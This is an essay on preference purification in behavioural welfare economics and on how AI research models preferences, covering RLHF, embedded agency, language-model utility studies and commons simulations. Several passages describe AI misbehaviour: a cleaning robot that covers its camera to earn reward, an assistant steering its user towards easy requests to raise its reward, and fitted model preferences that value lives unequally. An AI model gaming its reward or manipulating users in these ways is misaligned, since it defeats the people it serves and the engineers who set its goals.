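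In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said at what prices they would sell it back. Every student could leave with either the mug or the money, yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Suppose that one woman has both valuations, and a policy takes her mug and pays her $5. She gains $1.88 by the lower valuation and loses $2.12 by the higher one. An economist who wants to know whether the policy made her better off must decide which valuation to use, and her choices do not settle it. (Engineers who build machines to learn people's preferences from their behaviour face the same problem.)

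### The cafeteria

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler (2003) illustrated the problem with a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the dishes at random, in the order she thinks best for the customers, or in the order that gives them what they would choose on their own. She often cannot carry out the last option, though it sounds the most respectful, because what they choose depends on her arrangement. Sunstein and Thaler concluded that she should use the order she thinks best for them. If she puts the fruit first and leaves the cake on the counter, anyone who wants cake can still take it. They called this libertarian paternalism. One of their real examples is the employer who enrols workers in a pension plan unless they opt out, which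 greatly increases enrolment.

In *Nudge* (2008), Sunstein and Thaler said they wanted to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They counted a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. By this standard, a cafeteria director deciding how to display food should work out what a customer would choose under those conditions. Economists who use this kind of standard practise behavioural welfare economics, and the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the procedure preference purification.

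Purification is easy to accept in some cases. Energy companies sometimes sell exactly the same product at different tariffs, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. Nobody supposes that these customers want to pay more. But cake and fruit have no such obvious ranking, which makes Sunstein and Thaler's argument harder to defend. They say that customers often have no true preference before the director arranges the counter. Yet their argument requires a preference that does not depend on the arrangement, because if even a perfectly attentive customer's choice varied with the order of the dishes, the director would have no standard to follow.

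### SuperReasoner at the counter

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that behavioural welfare economists treat a human being as if a rational agent were trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, the inner agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts through inattention, ignorance or weakness of will. Infante and colleagues object that psychologists can explain these distortions, but nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent. They also doubt that economists can identify this agent with the slow, reflective thinking that Kahneman contrasts with fast, automatic thinking. Reflective thinking evolved later, as an addition to the automatic kind, so they see no obvious reason to expect it to make every decision alone.

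Their main example is a man called Joe, who chooses whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory that holds every published fact. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose these facts do not settle which is better for him, all things considered, and he feels drawn, as Joe does, to whichever is at the front. He makes no error of reasoning if he takes it, so his choices may depend on the order of the dishes, as Joe's do.

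If SuperReasoner had to rank the two dishes, as an economist may insist a rational person must, he could pick a ranking arbitrarily and keep to it. But the ranking would be his own invention, and the director could not learn from it what Joe wants. SuperReasoner also does not need a ranking to avoid a money pump. Someone who refuses every trade keeps whatever she started with, so no dealer can exploit her, even though no fixed ranking of goods explains her refusals.

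The same difficulty arises with risk. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people break the independence axiom. In Savage's version, people choose first between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4:

| Gamble | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100% | – |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
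| 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1, and $2,500,000 a utility of v. If someone who maximises expected utility prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2, then 1 > 0.1v + 0.89, so v is below 1.1. If she also prefers gamble 4 to gamble 3, then 0.1v > 0.11, so v is above 1.1, which means no utility function fits both choices.

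Savage had these preferences at first. He then imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decided each gamble, and saw that in both choices 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took. With the other 11, he faced the same choice each time, between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain sum, so he reversed his preference for gamble 4 and felt that he had corrected an error. But reversing his other preference instead would also have satisfied the axioms. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that his reasoning led to the only correct answer, or that it would reveal what someone else had wanted all along.

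Infante and colleagues do allow economists to tidy up inconsistent choices for practical purposes. For example, a doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict one another. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed estimating how far the answers give too much weight to losses and to some probabilities, then removing these effects. Infante and colleagues accept this as "regularisation", or making untidy data fit a model, as long as the doctor does not claim to have discovered the patient's true preferences. People who make the inconsistent choices Allais described have not misjudged the odds, since the experimenter has told them what they are.

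### Joe in front of the mirror

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questioned these criticisms. (An Econ is Sunstein and Thaler's name for the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory.) He thinks that when people are well informed, think clearly and have their own interests in view, their preferences are good evidence of what benefits them, but he does not think that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. He also denied that purification requires an inner agent. His example is a customer who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. We can infer from these facts that the customer would choose fruit if he were fully rational, without assuming that he has an inner agent.

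In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied by adding to the story. Their Joe cares about his health but also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict with themselves. When he is hungry and looking at the cake, he gives more weight to pleasure. In front of the mirror, he notices his waistline and regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money for the cake and had to eat the cheaper fruit, he might have regretted that at the counter. An economist who counts only the regret at the mirror has already decided which of Joe's judgments is correct. Asking Joe which moment represents him best may not help, since his answer could also depend on where he is when asked.

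Hausman's method works well if a person's regrets all favour the same option, as an addict's may whenever he is calm. It is much less useful for cafeteria customers in general, because their taking more of whatever comes first is not evidence of regret.

### Beck's coherent customer

Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defined purified preferences without referring to any process of reasoning, which Hausman's reply had not done. The definition uses structural rationality, which requires a person's attitudes to fit together, however she came to have them. For example, if she intends to achieve something and believes that a certain act is necessary for it and up to her, she must also intend that act. Her purified preferences are those of an imaginary version of her who meets all such requirements and whose attitudes are otherwise as close as possible to her own.

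Suppose a customer intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires her to choose fruit, and knows that the choice is hers, but intends to take the cake. She would become coherent if she intended to take the fruit instead, or if she gave up the intention to stay healthy and took the cake. Each version differs from her by a single change, so we cannot use the definition to choose between them.

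Beck breaks such ties with widely shared opinions about welfare, for example that health is generally good for people. This is possible because Beck, like Hausman, treats preferences as evidence of welfare. If the customer's attitudes were coherent and she steadily preferred cake, her preference would outweigh the general opinion about health. Treating preferences as evidence also helps explain why the preferences of an imaginary person should matter to the actual person, who does not have them. They may still indicate what is good for her.

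Beck's definition avoids the inner agent, but it settles ties by general opinion, and in those cases the customer is no longer better off purely as judged by herself. The definition is also hard to apply to Joe, who prefers whichever of cake and fruit is in front. He may be coherent on every visit, since he need not hold conflicting attitudes at once. Beck acknowledges that the requirements philosophers have worked out mostly concern attitudes held at a single time, and that purification will also need requirements that cover changes over time.

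### Sugden's opportunity criterion

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden gave up the search for true preferences. The title comes from John Stuart Mill, who saw the market as a network of dealings that benefit everyone involved. Under Sugden's opportunity criterion, a person is better served if she keeps all her existing options and gains another. In the cafeteria, she gains if the director adds soup, loses if the director removes the cake, and neither gains nor loses if the director moves the cake to the back. This holds whether or not she has a stable ranking of the dishes.

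Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, compares this with choosing a pension at thirty. Other things being equal, a larger pension is better for you, even though you cannot know whether at eighty you will want a world cruise, a legacy for stray dogs or help with dementia. A financial adviser can recommend the larger pension without judging what matters in your life. Sugden thinks economists should advise citizens in the same way, as people who might agree on common institutions, rather than advise a benevolent planner on how to improve other people's lives.

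The criterion cannot rank two sets of options when neither contains the other. Suppose a man has £12 to spend on bread and milk, which both cost £1. If bread rises to £2 and milk falls to 50p, he can no longer buy twelve loaves, but he can now buy 24 pints of milk. This is a serious limitation because most economic policies change relative prices, and Crettez (2023) examines it in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*. Sugden has extended a related criterion so that it can compare how much opportunity different economic systems provide. A different problem is that some people want fewer options. The smoker who wishes she wanted cigarettes less might be glad if her local shop stopped selling them, but under the criterion this would count as a loss for her.

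### Thoma's defence of a partial ranking

The philosopher Johanna Thoma agrees with much of Sugden's criticism but thinks he did not need such a radical alternative. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020), she presents a dilemma for purification. If true preferences are actual states of mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently acts against her own better judgment, which is a poor description of someone who makes Allais's choices. If they are the preferences she would have under ideal conditions, they may be irrelevant to her present interests. A person who knew everything might not want to read, but this does not show that reading is worthless to someone who does not know everything.

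Thoma's solution starts from a person's desires about features of the options, such as taste, health and cost. People form preferences from these desires when they have to choose, and the desires are often too vague to determine a single ranking. So Joe may take cake on one visit and fruit on another without making a mistake either time.

She finds that this view supports a method developed by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. The economist first discards choices in which the person misunderstood her options, then counts one option as better than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. By this method, the woman with two valuations of her mug is better off if a policy takes it and pays her more than $7.12, and worse off if it pays her less than $3.12. The economist leaves the question open for sums in between. The method therefore ranks fewer outcomes than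 traditional welfare economists wanted, but unlike Sugden's criterion, it ranks some by how good they are for her.

Sugden replied that a person's underlying desires may change with the situation as much as his preferences do. Joe, for example, may care more about health itself when in front of the mirror. This gives good reason to expect wide gaps in the ranking, but a partial ranking is still possible where people make the same choice in every situation.

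Sugden also objected to the way Bernheim identifies misunderstandings. Bernheim and colleagues asked people to value the same investment twice, once knowing its final payout and once knowing its annual rate of return. If someone gave different answers and did not understand compound interest, the researchers treated her answer to the payout version as correct. Sugden compares the payout and the rate to two languages, neither more correct than the other. His objection is weaker here. At 7% a year, money grows to about 7.6 times its original value in 30 years, but someone who adds up 30 gains of 7% expects 3.1 times. If she undervalues the investment for this reason, she is wrong about a fact. Sugden is right, however, that a test of her mathematics does not show how she reached her valuation. The researchers could find out more by asking what payout she expected.

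Thoma is unsure whether economists should correct even mistakes of this kind. Anyone who respects people's decisions when those people are wrong about what is good for them might also be expected to respect their decisions about how to get it.

### Opportunity among other people

Sugden's criterion lets critics concerned about the deferential wife avoid the paternalism towards oppressed people that worried Khader. If her husband controls the money, an economist can count her lack of options as a loss without deciding whether her wish to please him is really her own. An income of her own would count as a gain even if she spent it exactly as he liked.

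But Sugden values opportunity as something each person has, and relational critics would point out that one person's opportunities depend on what others do. Suppose the five users of the lake may each take at most 1.2 units. If the limit ends, each can choose from more catches, but if they all pursue their own interests, each will earn 4 instead of 7.2. So whether they have gained opportunity depends on whether we count the catches open to each or the earnings they can actually obtain. Sugden could answer that the users may agree to keep the limit, since he addresses citizens as possible parties to an agreement.

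Dependence on care is harder to include. A pension gives someone the opportunity to pay for help with dementia only if another person is available to provide it, and a pensioner who needs that help may be unable to choose. Feminist economists would also ask what the carer gave up. *Taking psychology seriously* calls the criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient. The paper takes the standpoint of self-determination theory, a psychological theory that people need connection with others as well as autonomy and competence. Having more options does not guarantee that connection.

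Relational critics could also object to how people use their power over one another. If a cake supplier pays the cafeteria director to put cake at the front, every dish is still available, so by Sugden's criterion the customers lose nothing. Elster might call this manipulation, because the director is shaping what the customers want for someone else's purposes.

### The authority to choose

Economists traditionally gave authority to a person's preferences. In *Opportunity as Mutual Advantage*, Sugden (2010) instead treats people as "responsible rather than rational agents". Joe may buy cake today, regret it tonight and buy it again tomorrow. He has no stable ranking that an economist could use to measure his welfare, but he can still have the authority to choose his own lunch and take responsibility for the result.

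Sunstein and Thaler also protect much of this authority, since they leave the cake on the counter, but they would not let freedom of choice override every concern for welfare. They differ from Sugden mainly over whether the director may arrange the dishes for the customers' own good. Joe's authority to choose makes the decision his, but an economist still needs other evidence to show that it left him better off. He has this authority even if other people helped shape his wants, but only as long as others let his decisions stand.

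## The rational agent in artificial intelligence and its critics, 1995 to 2026

An engineer who builds a machine to order Joe's lunch must give it some way of telling a good lunch from a bad one, whereas an economist can leave the choice to Joe. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) usually took their way of doing this from decision theory and economics.

### Machina economicus

In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the field's standard textbook. They sorted research by whether it aimed at systems that think or act, and by whether it copied humans or followed an ideal of rationality. They built their book around systems that act rationally. They defined an ideal rational agent as one that takes the action expected to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and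 its built-in knowledge. An automated taxi, for instance, should be safe, fast, legal, comfortable and profitable. These aims conflict, so the designer may use a utility function to set how much speed is worth a given loss of comfort.

The taxi fits two assumptions that critics had found implausible for people. Its designer sets its preferences, and it has a clear boundary, since it receives information through its sensors and acts through its wheels and brakes.

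Twenty years later, in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2015), David Parkes and Michael Wellman described the aim of AI as building a synthetic *Homo economicus*, which they called *machina economicus*. They claimed only that machines might come close enough to the ideal for economic theory to be useful. They suggested that economists' advice on designing markets may suit machines better than it suits people. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, nobody can do better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to her. People in experiments often bid more, but a programmer can make a machine bid that value with one line of code.

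### Rewards from choices

The rules of chess define winning, so the designer of a chess program can write down what it should aim for. Nobody has a formula for a tactful reply or a good summary. Engineers therefore estimate one from people's choices, usually with a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a reward r, and the probability that a person chooses A over B depends on the difference between their rewards:

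P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose that people compare three answers, 100 times for each pair. They choose A over B 75 times, which is odds of 3 to 1, so the reward difference r_A − r_B is ln 3, or about 1.10. They choose B over C 60 times, so r_B − r_C is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If we set r_C at 0, then r_B is 0.41 and r_A is 1.50. These rewards imply that people will choose A over C about 82 times. If they do so only 60 times, no three rewards can reproduce all the choices. The best fit is then about 0.77 for A and 0.07 for B, which gives 67% for A over B, 52% for B over C and 68% for A over C, instead of the observed 75%, 60% and 60%.

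In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers train a reward model to predict such numbers for answers that nobody has compared. They then adjust a language model, a program trained to continue text, so that it produces answers with a high predicted reward. Bradley and Terry's formula measures the distance between two options by how consistently people choose one over the other, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern measured it by the gambles a person would accept. If everyone always picks A over B, however narrowly they prefer it, the distance estimated by Bradley and Terry's formula has no upper limit.

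The formula also cannot distinguish a hesitant person from a divided group. The gap between A and B is 1.10 whether everyone picks A three times out of four or three-quarters of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that engineers almost always pool the choices of many people, and that other researchers have shown this to be equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, an option gets one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Then A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. B receives the highest reward, although three of the five people prefer A to B and A would have come first without C.

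Bradley and Terry's formula is the two-option case of a rule that AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality. Under this rule, the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(βU), where U is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses what she prefers. Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves their product unchanged, so a person who tends to pick what she likes behaves exactly like someone with the opposite tastes who tends to pick what she dislikes. An engineer has to assume something about how people make mistakes to rule out the second person, even though she sounds absurd.

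### An agent inside its world

A boundary separates the textbook agent from the environment it observes and acts on. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, asked what happens without that boundary. They compared Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the real world. Alexei sees the game on a screen, acts on it through buttons, and could in principle hold a model of the whole game in his head. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to understand, and that world is too large for her to hold a complete model of it in her head.

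An agent that is part of the world cannot have a complete model of it, because the agent has fewer possible states than the world does. Suppose a world consists of ten switches, four of which make up the agent. The world can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and the agent in only 2⁴ = 16, so each state of the agent must stand for 64 states of the world on average. A larger memory does not solve the problem, because the memory is also part of the world. Even an agent made of nine switches would have only 512 states to represent the world's 1,024.

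An embedded agent also has trouble reasoning about actions it will not take. Suppose a machine must take either $5 or $10, can read its own program, and chooses by searching for proofs about what each action would bring. It might find a proof that taking $5 brings $5 and taking $10 brings nothing, and so take the $5. Because it never takes the $10, the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense, in which any "if" statement with a false first half is true. Demski and Garrabrant used a theorem of mathematical logic to explain how a machine could find such a proof. Savage's cook does not have this problem, because her table of acts and consequences is ready before she chooses.

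Demski and Garrabrant also argued that nothing in nature marks where the agent ends. If a warehouse robot keeps its map on a distant server, we may count the server as part of the robot or part of its surroundings. Bateson had raised the same question about a blind man and his stick. Where we draw the boundary can affect safety. If a cleaning robot is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, it can earn as much by covering the camera as by cleaning, and an engineer who treats the camera as part of the robot might overlook this.

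The model can still be useful for building machines. A thermostat works without a theory of itself, and most programs work in small worlds that an engineer has defined for them. In the fishing fleet example, an analyst could correct the table of states because he stood outside the problem. A machine lacks that advantage if it has to draw up its own table and its actions change the sea.

### Dignum's relational AI

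The Dutch computer scientist Virginia Dignum (2022), in *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint for different reasons. She writes that an AI agent is mostly unaware of its role in its environment and of how its actions change that environment. She also thinks the field's picture of intelligence is individualistic, whether researchers try to copy human thought or improve on it. She proposes extending Russell and Norvig's classification of AI by adding social or collective reasoning to the human-like and rational kinds, and change, or reaction, to thinking and acting.

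Dignum grants that the assumption of rationality is simple, applies to many situations, and yields testable predictions. She considers it suitable for well-defined tasks where all the necessary information is available, but much less suitable for systems that deal with people, who act from habit, convention and emotion, and within relations of power. She also argues that a machine cannot optimise utility when nobody fully knows the utility function. That claim goes too far, because an agent can maximise expected utility while uncertain about what people want, just as it can while uncertain about the weather.

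Her argument about dependence is stronger. An AI system depends on mined materials and on many people to label its data and keep it running, so its apparent autonomy is misleading. She therefore describes AI as a system of people and technology, and holds that only the people can be responsible for what it does. In this she follows the feminist writer Alison Adam, who in 1995, the year of Russell and Norvig's textbook, asked whether we are prepared to accept such systems in our lives, rather than what intelligence is.

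Dignum also draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person's identity is rooted in her connections with others. She quotes the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who bases human dignity on the capacity to live in community with others, whereas Kantian philosophers base it on the capacity for self-government. Dignum suggests borrowing a rule from medical ethics that a breach of an ethical principle is justifiable if it is likely to enhance communal relationships.

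Khader would probably worry about this rule. Suppose a home-care system could tell the deferential wife that her husband has been moving her savings into his own account. Saying nothing would avoid conflict between them. A follower of Ubuntu could answer that this marriage is not a communal relationship in the required sense, since Dignum stresses that nobody's rights are greater than another's. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on equal rights, and not only on the value of relationships, to decide which relationships deserve protection.

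### Norms in place of preferences

Dignum rejects the rational agent as a model of society. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues focus on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. They attack four assumptions they find in most of this work: that people approximately maximise a utility function, that rational agents should maximise expected utility, that a machine serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a machine serving many should satisfy their preferences added together.

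Their main objection is that people form preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or beauty, so a list of someone's choices does not reveal how she would choose in a new kind of case. A standard reward function is also limited because it adds up rewards that each depend only on the current state and action. In the case of the woman who has promised to take only 1.2 units of fish from the lake, a reward that depends only on today's catch cannot distinguish breaking the promise from taking the same catch without having promised anything. An engineer can add "has promised" to the description of the state, as Savage would have done, but must first know that promises matter to the woman.

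A utility function over whole histories can represent the promise, but allowing such functions may let too many different preferences fit the same behaviour. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples more than oranges. Her purchases are equally consistent with placing all value on buying exactly ten apples and then two oranges. The two utility functions have different implications for what to buy her next week.

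Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning machines with the norms of their social roles. They argue that engineers already do something like this but describe it incorrectly. People who compare answers for a reward model usually judge which answer follows the instructions better or is less harmful, not which one they would like for themselves. On this view, their choices are evidence about a standard, much as examiners' marks are evidence about what makes an essay good.

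The standard for a general assistant would be a good human assistant, who admits uncertainty about what someone wants, leaves hard choices to her, lets her values change without manipulating them, and refuses to help harm others. A system that maximises one reward across all its tasks could behave quite differently. If an assistant receives a reward of 9 for each easy request and 5 for each hard one, five of each bring 70 and ten easy requests bring 90. It could therefore increase its reward by persuading its user to make only easy requests.

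Roles also have problems, since "wife" is a role too, and Hill's deferential wife meets one traditional standard for it perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its norms. This helps only if people can refuse an agreement without great loss, which was Oshana's point about the wife whose husband controls the money. Norms also conflict, as when a helpful answer is not a harmless one, and a machine that must act needs some way to rank them. An economist could correctly call this ranking a preference ordering, but it would be an ordering for the role, which people could criticise and revise, and not an estimate of what any one person wants.

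### An audit of 94 papers

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common these assumptions are. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the 94 that dealt centrally with value alignment. Two coders answered a list of questions about each paper. Of the 94 papers, 79% did not define or describe values, 82% used preferences to represent them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Only 9% based values on principles. The people whose values the system was supposed to follow were not identified in 91% of the papers.

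The way they chose the papers explains part of this result. Their four starting papers are mostly about learning from human feedback, so the papers that cite them tend to use or discuss that technique, and Smart and colleagues point out that utility maximisation is an inherent part of it. The 87% therefore applies to a large and influential branch of alignment research, but a sample that started from work on legal rules or safety engineering might have given a very different figure.

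The coders also often disagreed. Smart and colleagues put their overall agreement at around 85%, but the rates they list for 15 questions average about 70%. Even high agreement can arise by chance when one answer is very common. If two coders each answered "yes" at random 87% of the time, they would agree on about 77% of papers. The kappa statistic corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Mean kappa was 0.467 on whether papers treated values as preferences or principles and 0.365 on utility maximisation, which is moderate at best. It was 0.028 on whether papers treated values as individual or collective. The audit is therefore fairly good evidence that preferences dominate this branch of research. It provides almost no evidence that most papers took an individual view of values, which is the claim that matters most to relational critics.

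Smart and colleagues also noticed that researchers increasingly replace human judges with language models. This adds another step at which the utility function may fail to fit. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models on estimating a person's preferences, such as how much she would pay for an item, using flights, apartments and hotels. They found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. A utility function fitted to such estimates may therefore describe preferences that neither the person nor the model has.

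### Must a capable machine be consistent?

Stephen Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others expected advanced machines to act as if they maximised expected utility, because a machine that broke the axioms would lose resources to anyone who exploited it, as in the money pump. If they are right, the expected utility model will fit capable machines even where it does not fit people.

The argument is weakest for completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose a travel program holds a week in Rome with a £10 voucher and has no preference between that and a week in the mountains, so it accepts a swap for the mountains. It also has no preference between the mountains and Rome without the voucher, so it accepts a second swap and ends up £10 worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a remedy proposed by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which is that the program must never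 accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up Rome with the voucher, it refuses Rome without it and keeps the mountains. Its preferences remain incomplete, but nobody can exploit them in this way.

Even a successful argument would be little help in predicting what a machine will do, because a machine that does nothing maximises a utility function that gives the highest value to doing nothing. Sen had made much the same point about people. For many utility functions, finding the best action would also take an impractical amount of computation. An engineer may still want to design a machine that chooses consistently, because its choices are easier to predict, but this does not prove that every capable machine will choose consistently.

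### The preferences of language models

Whether machines do turn out that way is partly an empirical question. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers put each pair in both orders, then fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

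P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve, so the model closely resembles Bradley and Terry's. It fitted the choices of larger language models better. The largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% for choices made by coin toss. Their utilities for gambles were also closer to the expected utility of the outcomes than those of smaller models. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

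Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model may deny this preference if asked directly. They derived the figure by fitting curves to many choices, so it depends on their utility model as well as on GPT-4o's answers. The answer format matters too, because a system that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot indicate that two outcomes are incomparable.

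The coherence does not seem to depend on the exact wording of the questions. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), it persisted when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages, reworded them or changed the labels on the options. But the paper also argues that a model's preferences change with the context in which people deploy it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had left out of the fitting.

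Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test in *Incoherent Values?* by checking whether the preferences extend to new cases. They turned 100 of Mazeika's outcomes into ladders of seven versions, each slightly better than the last, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model that prefers an outcome to an alternative should still prefer it after the outcome improves. With GPT-5.4, the chance of choosing the ladder's outcome rose or stayed level at every step in only 41.3% of the pairings of a ladder with an alternative, or 58.6% when the model could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, with 54.1% and 74.3%, which counts against the idea that scale alone brings coherence.

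These percentages may overstate how erratic the models are, since a single small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If the six steps were independent, a model that passed each one 86% of the time would pass a whole ladder about 40% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues also used another language model to write the ladders, though human reviewers and further tests removed many doubtful ones. Their results show that a good fit to one set of choices does not rule out failures just outside it.

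Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the preferences motivate the models. They had models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. The models were told that this was a competition and that its sponsor would fund a certain outcome if they won. Other models then judged the work without knowing which outcome each piece was for. Work done for an outcome the model ranked high beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, because telling them to make an effort produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. Work done for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against work with no cause attached.

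Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motives that carry over to other settings. Role norms might also explain the results. A conscientious translator works equally hard for two charities, even if she would rather give her own money to one of them, and may do poor work for a cause she finds repugnant. The experiment cannot distinguish a machine without motives from one that follows such a norm. Either way, an engineer could not use the fitted utilities to predict how well the models would work.

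### Machines built to the model

A theory that describes people badly may still describe machines well, because engineers can build machines to match it. A program that bids in auctions for a fixed sum of money is close to *machina economicus*, and experiments on human bidders don't count against using the theory to design it.

The case is different when a machine learns its goals from people. Suppose a cafeteria robot arranges the counter and learns from the choices of Joe, who takes whatever is at the front. If the robot happens to put the cake there, it will infer that Joe strongly prefers cake and leave the cake where it is. The robot may maximise expected reward without a mistake and still be wrong about Joe, because its reward function was built on a false description of how he chooses.

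Language models lie somewhere between these cases. Smart and colleagues see no reason for surprise when models trained according to the axioms of rational choice behave as those axioms predict. They are partly right, but engineers maximise a reward while training a model, and the finished model need not have that reward, or any other, as its own goal. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models from different families have increasingly similar utilities, which they tentatively attribute to overlap in the text used to train them. If so, even a machine that satisfied all four axioms would get its preferences largely from what people have written, much as Hayek acquired his taste for Jane Austen from his society.

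Mazeika and colleagues found some of these preferences morally unacceptable, a judgment that none of the axioms could have supplied. They therefore proposed replacing the preferences, despite their consistency, and tried this by adjusting a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly based on American census data.

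## Tests of language-model agents that share a resource, 2024 to 2026

Mazeika and colleagues questioned models one at a time, and no model's answer affected another's. Other researchers have given several models a resource to share, as Ostrom did with students. If the agents use up the resource, they may have reasoned badly about their own interests or reasoned well about interests that conflict. Critics of rational autonomy can use each explanation to support a different argument.

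### Fishing in GovSim

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a language model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, so from a full lake the five can take 10 tonnes each every month without shrinking the stock. If fewer than 5 tonnes are left, the fish never recover. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a river.

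The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full twelve months in 53% of its runs. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never did, and their resource usually collapsed within two months. Early collapse greatly reduces the catch. Five fishers who each take 10 tonnes a month get 120 tonnes each over the year, but only 20 each if they empty the lake at once.

These collapses could be consistent with rational selfishness. A fisher who expects the other four to take 10 tonnes each can take the remaining 60, but this is only half of what she would catch in a year of restraint. If she expects the others to empty the lake, she has no reason to leave any fish in it. Agents may therefore ruin the lake either because they cannot foresee the result or because they are selfish and expect the worst of each other.

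Piatti and colleagues thought the models lacked foresight. In a separate test, they asked each model to choose a catch without group discussion, and the models that did better on this test also kept the resource going much longer. Even the best model chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Discussion helped the models, as it had helped Ostrom's students, and overuse rose by 22% when the researchers removed the monthly discussion from four of the more successful models.

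Another experiment used a version of Kant's test, in which each agent's memory included a sentence saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the stock would shrink the next month. Runs then lasted about four months longer on average. This seems to support Roemer's idea that people cooperate by imagining everyone acting as they do. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which many could not work out for themselves, so the number may have helped more than the moral reasoning.

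### An energy reserve

To distinguish poor foresight from rational selfishness, researchers need to know what a competent selfish agent would do. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) calculated this for four households that share an energy reserve. Each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of spare electricity by day and needs 10 kWh at night, but it can reduce that need by switching off up to 3 kWh of use. If each stores its own surplus, it is still 2.75 kWh short every night before switching anything off, and the four together are 11 kWh short.

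The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts half full. If S is the energy in it, K its capacity and r the speed at which it renews itself, the amount it gains each day is

inflow = r × S × (1 − S/K)

The inflow is highest when the reserve is half full and falls to zero when the reserve is empty. The researchers changed only r, which determines whether the maximum inflow covers the 11 kWh the households lack.

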